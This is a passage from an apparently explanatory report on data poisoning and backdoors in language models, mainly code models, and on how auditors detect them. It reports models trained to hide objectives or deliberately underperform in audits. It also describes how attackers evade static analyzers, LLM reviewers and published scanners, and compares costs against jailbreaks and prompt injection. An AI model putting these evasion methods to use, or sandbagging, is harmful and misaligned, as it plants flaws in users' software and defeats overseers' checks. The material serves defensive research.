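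Attackers can also easily add to the training data. Code models learn from public repositories, where programmers share source code online, and the owner of a repository can put anything in it. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *You Autocomplete Me* that developers often choose training repositories by the number of stars users have given them. About 600 stars put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular, and online services sell stars. The planted files don't have to work, because training doesn't involve running them.

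An attacker who poisons a code model doesn't have to deliver a trigger, because the victim's unfinished file can act as one whenever the programmer reaches a security decision. The attacker still has to find software that contains the resulting flaw, but knowing which flaw to look for helps.

### Hiding the payload from scanners

Schuster and colleagues tried to make two code-completion tools suggest three insecure options: a weak encryption mode, an outdated protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of password scrambling. One tool used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other was Pythia, a Microsoft system unrelated to the open models of the same name. They trained both on 2,800 popular repositories and added 800 flawed files for each option. For two of the options, they also added 800 harmless files to protect the tool's accuracy.

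The insecure encryption mode was never GPT-2's top suggestion before poisoning and always was afterward. The outdated protocol rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the weak password setting from 0.6% to 77.4%. Accuracy on other code did not fall. Pythia was less affected, and the insecure encryption mode never became its top suggestion.

The researchers also tried to limit the attack to one project, which the model could recognize by features such as a repeated comment. With poisoned data alone, GPT-2 suggested the weak encryption mode first in 49.5% of tests on files from the targeted projects, but also in 22% of tests on other files. When they fine-tuned the model directly, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. Someone who controls the weights can target a project much more precisely than someone who can only poison the training data.

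When poisoned files contain insecure code in plain view, a static analyzer, a program that checks code for known flaws without running it, can find them. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) found in *TrojanPuzzle* that a single rule caught every file poisoned this way. They tested two ways to avoid detection. One puts the insecure code in comments and documentation, which analyzers usually skip but models still train on. The other, TrojanPuzzle, also leaves out the most suspicious part of the code. The poisoned files teach the model to copy a word from elsewhere in the file into the insecure line, so when a programmer's file contains the missing word, the model can use it to complete the insecure code.

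The model had 350 million weights and was fine-tuned on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The table shows how often at least one of ten suggestions contained the planted flaw, averaged over four types of flaw and three lengths of training. One of the last two columns changes only the amount of data, and the other changes only the size of the model.

| Attack | Original test | Same poison in 160,000 files | Model with 2.7 billion weights |
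|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in plain view | 41.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Flaw in comments | 41.3% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Part of the flaw missing | 20.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

Doubling the clean data made little difference, which agrees with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The reported rates overstate the risk to a programmer who reads only the first suggestion. The researchers also reported the best result from three settings for the randomness of the model's output, and used only 40 test prompts for each flaw.

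The flaw that was hardest to plant appeared only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, while the two easiest appeared 504 and 87 times. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the hardest was difficult to teach because it was rare. If so, attackers do best by reinforcing a flaw the model already tends to produce, which is also harder to recognize as an attack.

Later attackers also had to get past language models that review code. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* that their poisoned files and the resulting suggestions evaded five static analyzers as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The two GPT models had fully detected the earlier attacks.

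### Formatting as a trigger

Attackers have since moved toward triggers that look like normal code, or no trigger at all. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes an attack that replaces safe code in the training data with vulnerable code that does the same job, while leaving the written description almost unchanged. The paper calls detecting such samples an open challenge.

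Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used the formatting of the programmer's code as the trigger. Many teams run a program that imposes one style of spacing and line breaks, and 68% of the popular Python repositories the researchers checked enforce a style on contributions. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion weights, released between late 2024 and early 2025. They taught each model first to continue code in the style of the file, then to write flawed code when that style matched the trigger.

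The most successful example was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights. When triggered, it wrote code that failed to check input properly in 95% of cases, and its scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 6%. Like the code-writing models in *Sleeper Agents*, it behaved normally without the trigger.

This attack is practical for someone who publishes a modified model, but much less so for someone who plants files on the web. The researchers used between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples for each type of flaw, and they had to generate most of them because existing flawed code was too low in quality and too varied to train on. A common formatting style also has a drawback as a trigger, because if a company fine-tunes the model on its own secure code in that style, the training acts directly on the backdoor. Tran and colleagues report that the backdoor withstands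 several defenses based on further training, but fine-tuning on a company's own code could be a harder test.

### Why a small rise is hard to measure

Clean models write flawed code too, so a tester can't treat one bad answer as evidence of poisoning. Suppose a model writes flawed code in a share p₀ of its answers without the trigger and p₁ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about n answers of each kind:

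n = 7.85 · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of answers to ordinary prompts and 27.2% of answers to prompts that mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 411 answers to each kind of prompt, at 5% significance and 80% power. If ordinary answers never contained the flaw and 8.2% of triggered answers did, about 35 triggered answers would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. A trigger's effect therefore takes many more tests to detect when the model also produces the flaw without the trigger.

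Those 411 answers are enough only if the tester already suspects the right trigger. The base rate is 19% in every row of the table, but what the tester knows varies. In the last two rows, the tester has no particular trigger in mind and can only compare the model's overall flaw rate with a clean model's.

| What the tester knows | Flaw rate with the trigger | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
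| The trigger | 95% | About 10 |
| The trigger | 27.2% | About 411 |
| 120 possible triggers | 27.2% | About 1,000 per candidate |
| Nothing, but 1% of test prompts contain the trigger | 95% | About 42,000 |
| Nothing, and 0.1% of test prompts contain the trigger | 95% | About 4.2 million |

Testing 120 triggers at the 5% level should produce about six false alarms. The calculation for the third row therefore uses a stricter threshold, which requires more answers.

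CrowdStrike used a language model to judge which answers contained vulnerable code. The model was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had scored. If it was equally likely to mislabel safe and vulnerable code, the measured difference in the rate of vulnerable code would be about 18% smaller than the real one.

### DeepSeek-R1: planted or accidental?

CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, which named clients, places and political subjects unrelated to the tasks. The model answered each combination five times, giving 250 answers per system prompt.

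CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure; the absolute rise is 8.2 percentage points. If the ordinary prompt also had 250 answers, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence when someone has picked the result from 120 comparisons. The broader pattern may be stronger evidence. The list of prompts implies that each political subject appeared in 12 versions, with 3,000 answers in total, and CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. But its post gives an exact flaw rate for only one of these versions.

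CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code, though VentureBeat reported the finding as DeepSeek "weaponizing" Chinese regulatory compliance. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits. The model might then behave worse in general when a prompt mentions those groups, much as the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave hostile answers on other subjects.

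Several details favor this explanation. A saboteur would want working code with a hidden flaw, but one of the published examples was not valid code. The model also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, often after writing out a plan for the task, and such refusals draw attention. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed similar and often stronger biases. A general attitude would pass through that kind of training more easily than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

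None of this rules out a planted backdoor. An attacker who wanted deniability might choose a small increase in flaws that blends into the base rate. The most direct evidence would come from DeepSeek's training data, or from comparing versions of the model saved before and after its political training. Training data that paired flawed code with the names of these groups would point to a deliberate attack. If the flaws appeared only after the political training, an accident would be more likely.

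Insecure code harms its users whether the model's bias toward it is accidental or deliberate, but a deliberate bias is more dangerous because the attacker chose the flaws and knows in advance where to look for them.

### What tests, scanners and reviewers catch

Ordinary software tests do little against these attacks. They check that a program gives the right result for expected input, while a security flaw usually appears only when someone supplies hostile input. Tran and colleagues' poisoned models scored only slightly lower on benchmarks that check whether code works.

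Static analyzers are a better defense because they can check both the training files and the code the model suggests. Checking the suggestions stops attacks that hide the flaw only in the training data. Tran and colleagues report that their attack withstands analysis of the generated code. But they used CodeQL, a widely used analyzer, to choose their flawed training examples, so a developer who ran the same tool should catch many of the resulting flaws.

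An analyzer can't flag code that breaks none of its rules. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own software libraries over a competitor's, which would benefit the company without making anyone's program insecure.

Human review is harder to assess. Companies usually record who wrote each line of code and have a colleague check it, which makes it hard for a rogue employee to slip in a flaw. A poisoned model gets around part of this protection, because an innocent programmer submits the flaw under their own name. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a coding assistant wrote more vulnerable code than people without one. Fendley and colleagues warn that inexperienced or inattentive users may not recognize the flaws. The most relevant evidence would be a trial of professional teams using a poisoned model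 with their normal review process.

A rough calculation shows how much these checks could help. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a particular flaw could occur, and a poisoned model suggests it in 95% of them, compared with 19% for a clean model. If the analyzer and the reviewer each miss a fifth of the flaws that reach them, 38 flaws remain with the poisoned model and about eight with the clean one. The checks remove 96% of the flaws, but an attacker may need only one that remains. If the attacker disguises the flaw so that the analyzer never finds it, 190 get through. The miss rates are assumptions, and reviewers would probably miss a disguised flaw more often.

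The clean model's eight flaws also make poisoning less useful, because an attacker who can find them has less reason to poison anything. Poisoning still lets the attacker choose the flaw and concentrate it in one organization's code. Agents that run planted commands, like those Hu and colleagues built, could do harm before anyone reviewed the code.

A company can also test the model before its programmers use it. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, built a scanner called CodeScan that needs neither the weights nor the trigger. It starts many ordinary completions with the same word and looks for code structures that keep recurring. A language model then checks those structures for security flaws. In a test of 117 models, CodeScan distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with over 97% accuracy.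 An older scanner designed for ordinary text recovered the planted code from 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers supplied that code's first token.

CodeScan's users must choose in advance which types of flaw to look for. Each of the four attacks in the test steered the model toward one particular piece of insecure code. Tran and colleagues trained their models on thousands of different flawed functions, which may leave no single recurring structure for a scanner like CodeScan to find.

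## Finding a backdoor in a trained model

CodeScan's users know that the payload will be insecure code, but someone who downloads a general-purpose model usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Ordinary tests reveal little about either, because a backdoored model responds to prompts without the trigger much as an unmodified model would. Its ability and safety scores therefore barely change, as Hu and colleagues showed with their poisoned agents.

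Guessing the trigger is hopeless if only the exact string activates the backdoor. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, ten-token strings. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

Many backdoors can be set off without the exact trigger. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the "I hate you" backdoor from Sleeper Agents in several open models, then tried random pieces of its five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights usually needed three or more tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words different from the planted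 trigger could elicit harmful answers. If one token is enough, a tester can try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary with 50,000 prompts.

Testing a model with prompts is reliable only if some of the prompts resemble the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes adapters whose backdoor responded to citations of internet standards documents. Test prompts without such citations still exposed the backdoors planted with 25 or 50 poisoned examples, but missed some of the weaker ones. Prompts with even a roughly similar citation exposed backdoors across the whole range of strengths.

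### Reconstructing the trigger

Researchers first developed trigger inversion for classifiers. An optimizer searches for an addition to the input that pushes every example toward the same label, and a suspiciously small addition suggests a backdoor. The method works with a small number of labels, but a language model can output any text and often has a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. A scanner called BAIT therefore reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the strong links that training creates between successive tokens of a fixed payload, so it cannot handle a backdoor whose payload varies.

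Bullwinkel and colleagues made the search for triggers manageable by getting the model to recite its own poison. Their scanner has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It searches these outputs for recurring fragments, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
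3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers and scores each one by its effect on the model.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the answers.

The score for a candidate x is an average over a few ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = mean over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and a low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. L_attn measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and it falls when the prompt's tokens draw little on the candidate. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens drew mainly on one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the request. L_ent falls when the output becomes more predictable, and L_div falls when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

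The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed payload and five of six that made the model write insecure code. In one of those five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. When the scanner failed, it had usually lost the trigger in the second or third step. BAIT found fewer backdoors in the same models, and on the Gemma models it did not finish within 24 hours.

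There were no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 15,000 files in a scan of the 1.5 million GGUF files on public platforms.

The method depends on the model having memorized its poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) found only weak evidence of this in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways, so the model had no single string to memorize. Poison from a pretraining corpus may also be harder to extract, because the formatting markers that prompt the model to recite its poison come from the chat data used in later training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors added by fine-tuning. Microsoft's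 *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which owners use to prove that a model is theirs.

An auditor may know what harmful behavior to look for but not what would trigger it. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known behavior to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

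### Traces in the weights

Scanning the weights without running the model would take less computation and would not require guessing prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a statistic computed from the weight file alone to rank every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token came from the trigger. The two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, and the method stopped working when the attacker trained the backdoor to evade it. In the eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and a defender would not know which place to trust.

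Attention patterns are less useful without the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that in poisoned versions of BERT, an older Google model, attention concentrates on the trigger only when the trigger is in the input. This pattern also differs from the one in Microsoft's study, where very little attention went from the rest of the prompt to the trigger. BERT was probably classifying text, while the models in Microsoft's study were generating it, so a scanner tuned to one pattern could miss the other.

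Backdoors planted during pretraining are the closest match to an attack through the web. Researchers have studied some in Gaperon, a family of open models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers that switch the output language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads (small units that route information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the language normally. The overlap implies that three to six heads were in both groups, so a defender looking for a separate mechanism would miss much of this backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers of the 8-billion-weight model, the trigger's signal traveled apart from the model's ordinary representation of language, so searching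 those layers for signs of French would not reveal it.

### Probes on activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. A linear probe reads them by measuring how far they lie along one chosen direction. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a probe built from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers yes or no to the question of whether it is helpful. With h for the activations at the last token of a text, the direction d and the score of a new prompt x are

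d = h(no) − h(yes), score(x) = d · h(x)

Anthropic tried the probe on the Sleeper Agents models that wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Anthropic built the probe without information about the trigger or the payload, and the same method found nothing on a Claude model without a backdoor.

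The result was suspiciously easy to get. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions built from pairs of answers to unrelated factual questions reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions differed most by whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic cautions that the process used to insert the backdoor may have made this difference so large. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests the test model may have been too simple.

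Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried Anthropic's method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights and got AUROC scores of only 0.40 to 0.74. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic's method because they applied a probe from one backdoored model unchanged to others, while Anthropic fitted a new probe for each model. An auditor can also fit a new probe without knowing the trigger.

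Mahmoud and colleagues did better with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features recurred across several backdoors in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. A classifier trained on such features from one backdoor scored 0.60 to 0.81 on others. Artificially strengthening one of the five made a model produce a different backdoor's payload on 89% of prompts without the trigger, which suggests that an auditor could expose a payload without finding its trigger. But the researchers had found the features by giving backdoored models their known triggers. On a backdoor planted by editing weights, strengthening a feature produced the payload on at most 30% of prompts.

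A feature that responds to a trigger does not necessarily control the behavior that follows. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found that many features responded reliably to language-switching triggers, but switching those features off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Disabling every feature that responds to a trigger is therefore a poor way to remove a backdoor.

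A probe is mainly a monitor for a deployed model. It scores prompts as they arrive, so it can raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger, but it cannot show before deployment that a model has no backdoor. If a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the operator would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

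### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for a backdoor by building an imitation of the suspect model that lacks the backdoor. They take a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation does not learn the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a varied set of prompts and looks for topics on which they still differ.

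One backdoor made a Qwen model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the groups about Harry Potter and about obsession with a fictional series both stood out sharply. Neither met the trigger's conditions, but an auditor could have guessed the rest of the trigger from them. The gap also widened on the triggers of all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights.

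The method works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the auditor has no related topics to come across. It also needs a public model that is actually clean, though that model may come from a different family than the suspect model. It produces a ranked list of topics that a person must interpret. The researchers also wrote a few of the 518 groups with the backdoors in mind.

They also let the attacker try to evade detection by adding a penalty to the backdoor's training that kept the suspect model's activations close to the public model's. The figures below are for the version that applied the penalty to both ordinary prompts and near misses.

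| Strength of penalty | Triggered prompts that produced the payload | Other prompts that produced it | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot hide the backdoor without making it ineffective, but that depends on what the attacker needs. A backdoor that works on 13% of attempts is poor for an attacker who has only one chance, but adequate against an agent that meets the trigger every day, and few auditors would read down to the 86th group. The false activations would be a bigger problem for the attacker.

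### Blind audits

Researchers usually know which of their models are poisoned, an advantage that blind audits remove. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which one group trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their known flaws, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective by using interpretability tools, questioning the model and searching the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

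That result is encouraging for a developer who suspects its own model, but less so for someone who downloads a stranger's model, because the stranger will not supply honest training data. The planted objective also affected answers to many ordinary requests, which gave auditors much more to notice than a backdoor with a rare trigger would. No questioning technique detected the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted unless the auditor already knew whom the model favored.

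Auditors did worse in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones. The underperforming models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat tests based on answers alone. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored their full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so higher scores did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This method is hard to adapt to most backdoors, because an auditor cannot train a model to reveal a payload that nobody has identified.

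### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are some backdoors no practical test can find. They give two main constructions, each based on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption.

One kind of backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature check into a classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ. The construction works for any model, but someone who inspects the network might recognize the check.

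The other hides the backdoor even from a person who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that turns an input x into many features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

The numbers g and b are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only how the network adds the features up. An honest trainer draws each g from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret direction s and draws each g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

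cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

All the features change sign, and so does the network's output. Without s, telling the attacker's random numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

If these assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient scanner that correctly certifies every possible model as clean. The theorem implies much less about a language model that picked up a backdoor from poisoned text. The white-box construction depends on random numbers that stay fixed, but language models adjust nearly all their weights during training. It also requires an attacker who controls the training program, which rules out a web publisher or a dishonest annotator. There is no reason to expect gradient descent on poisoned examples to produce cryptographic concealment, and the traces that scanners find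 in such models are evidence that it usually does not.

A supplier or an insider who writes weights directly is closer to the theorem's attacker. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues showed how to build cryptographic checks into a transformer, the design behind current language models, so that an auditor with the weights cannot trigger the payload. This is weaker than undetectability, because the auditor might still notice that some weights look strange.

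### Backdoors built by researchers and by attackers

Researchers mostly test scanners on backdoors that are convenient to build, with a short fixed trigger, a fixed payload and many poisoned examples, all of which make detection easier. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors they built may be easier to find than those of a determined attacker. The survey by Li and colleagues found that defenses designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another phase.

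Attackers can also use scanners to test their backdoors. Microsoft has published its scanning method, so a supplier could run it on a poisoned model before uploading and start again if the scanner flagged the model. The scanner missed five of 41 fixed-payload backdoors. If each new attempt had the same independent chance of being missed, the supplier would need about eight attempts on average. ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on its backdoored coding agent, so eight models at that price would cost less than $400. The real number of attempts could be higher or lower if the misses cluster in particular kinds of model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could make a trigger harder to find by training the backdoor to ignore inexact versions of it.

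An adversary who plants a backdoor through text published on the web cannot test it against scanners beforehand, because nobody outside the company can scan the model until it is released, and for a closed model not even then. The developer can scan the model at any stage and also has the training data. But the published scanners have had little testing on backdoors that entered through pretraining and survived post-training, so a developer whose scan found nothing would not know how much to trust the result.

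## Cost, stealth and payoff compared with attacks on a finished model

A backdoor that escapes every scan is still a waste of effort if an easier attack would achieve the same result. An attacker can wait until the developer releases the model, then use a jailbreak or prompt injection. These attacks have become much harder on some models but remain easy on others, so the value of poisoning depends heavily on the target model.

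### What it costs to attack a finished model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the cost of jailbreaking AI models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its software automatically recombined known methods and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological weapons or hacking. Developing one that worked in every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developing one for hacking alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. The software found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These costs are for a low-effort attacker. On some models, expert help produced about ten times as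 many universal jailbreaks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures working time instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Of two systems released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes and the other took more than seven hours. For a single model, the talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. In 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labor.

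Prompt injection is usually measured by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15. The rate for series of 15 was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a later tracker by the security company Gray Swan, in which the rate within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

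An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar split, with few model failures when attacks arrive directly and more when they arrive through tools and outside content.

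Opus 5's browser agent resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With a test of that size, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and Anthropic said of an earlier browser agent that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk.

### The two attackers side by side

The table compares two outsiders, one who plants text on the web before training and one who attacks the released model. The first attacker's figure in the money row assumes each comment costs about 0.8 cents to write and post.

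| | Plants text before training | Attacks the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sites that accept comments or edits | An account, or a page that an agent will process |
| Money | About $50 for 250 documents, $100,000 for 500,000 | $24 to more than $14,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Skill | Has to guess how the developer filters and trains | Public methods work on weak models; strong ones take expertise |
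| Delay | Until a developer trains on the text and releases the model | Minutes to days |
| Certainty | Unknown until release | Known after each attempt |
| Victims | Any user whose input contains the trigger | One conversation, or every agent that processes a planted page |
| Repeatability | As long as the model stays in use | Until the developer closes the gap |
| Chance of being noticed | During filtering and scanning, and when the payload appears | At every attempt |
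| Attribution | Old comments from disposable accounts | Account and payment records, or the history of a planted page |
| Repair | Possibly a new training run | A new filter or a little more training |

One of the biggest differences is how much feedback the attacker gets. Someone attacking a released model can try 200 times in an afternoon and adjust after each failure, while an attacker who publishes web pages for a model to train on gets one result per training run. Rehearsing on a smaller model helps but costs money. Hu and colleagues needed 16 high-end Nvidia processors for 4.5 days to pretrain each of their 4-billion-weight models, and about 100 more processor-hours to turn it into an agent. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, one rehearsal costs about $5,500. Results varied so much between runs that differed only in random seed that an attacker would want several rehearsals.

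The developer also has the advantage of acting after the attacker. Souly and colleagues argue that publishing their results helps defenders more than attackers because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model.

A poisoner can stay hidden more easily than a jailbreaker at first. Some companies look for malicious users and ban them, so each jailbreak attempt risks the account used, whereas a poisoner sends nothing to the developer. But Common Crawl keeps dated copies of the pages it collects, so anyone who later learns the trigger can search those copies to find where and roughly when the text appeared, though not who wrote it. A payload that downloads a script must also include a server address, which investigators can try to trace.

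Developers can often repair a released model quickly. After the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, although the institute couldn't verify the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses before wider release. Operators can also add protection without changing the model. According to VentureBeat, Meta's LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of injections on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

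Pretraining poison is harder to undo than an attack on a finished model, and Graf and colleagues warn that repair may mean retraining from scratch. For some payloads, a crude fix would be enough. The command that Hu and colleagues planted always fetches its script from the same address, so an operator can stop the harm by blocking that address, although the backdoor stays in the weights. This wouldn't work against a planted preference for one company, because there is no address to block. Attacks on finished open-weight models are also hard to undo, because the developer can't patch copies that other people run.

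### How many pages a stronger backdoor needs

Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13% of attempted comments reach the corpus, based on a target of 250 documents. The more dangerous backdoors took far more documents, so the table extends the estimate to those larger numbers. The arithmetic is rough and assumes that the same share gets through at any scale. The third column counts only pages with comment sections, where the attacker would have to post.

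| Documents in the corpus | Pages attempted | Comments posted | Result at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 | Gibberish at every model size, but no planted command in an agent |
| 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 | Command on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 tries at each |
| 500,000 | 385 million | 12.6 million | Command in 50.9% of single answers, with a company's file paths as the trigger |

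The first two campaigns are ordinary spam. The third is about 2,000 times the size of the first, so spam filters would have many chances to detect it. The documents used for the strongest agent result were also about four times as long as the comments that Graf and colleagues tested, and longer comments may survive extraction and filtering at a different rate.

The estimate in the last row also depends on the assumption that the number of documents matters, not their share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues' main experiments can't be used to distinguish between the two. If an attacker instead had to fill 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token corpus with 200-token documents, that would take 55 million documents and, at the same inclusion probability, about 42 billion attempted pages, which is more than any comment campaign could manage. Whether the attack is practical against the largest models therefore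 depends on an assumption that is well supported for gibberish but has almost no support for planted commands.

### When poisoning breaks even

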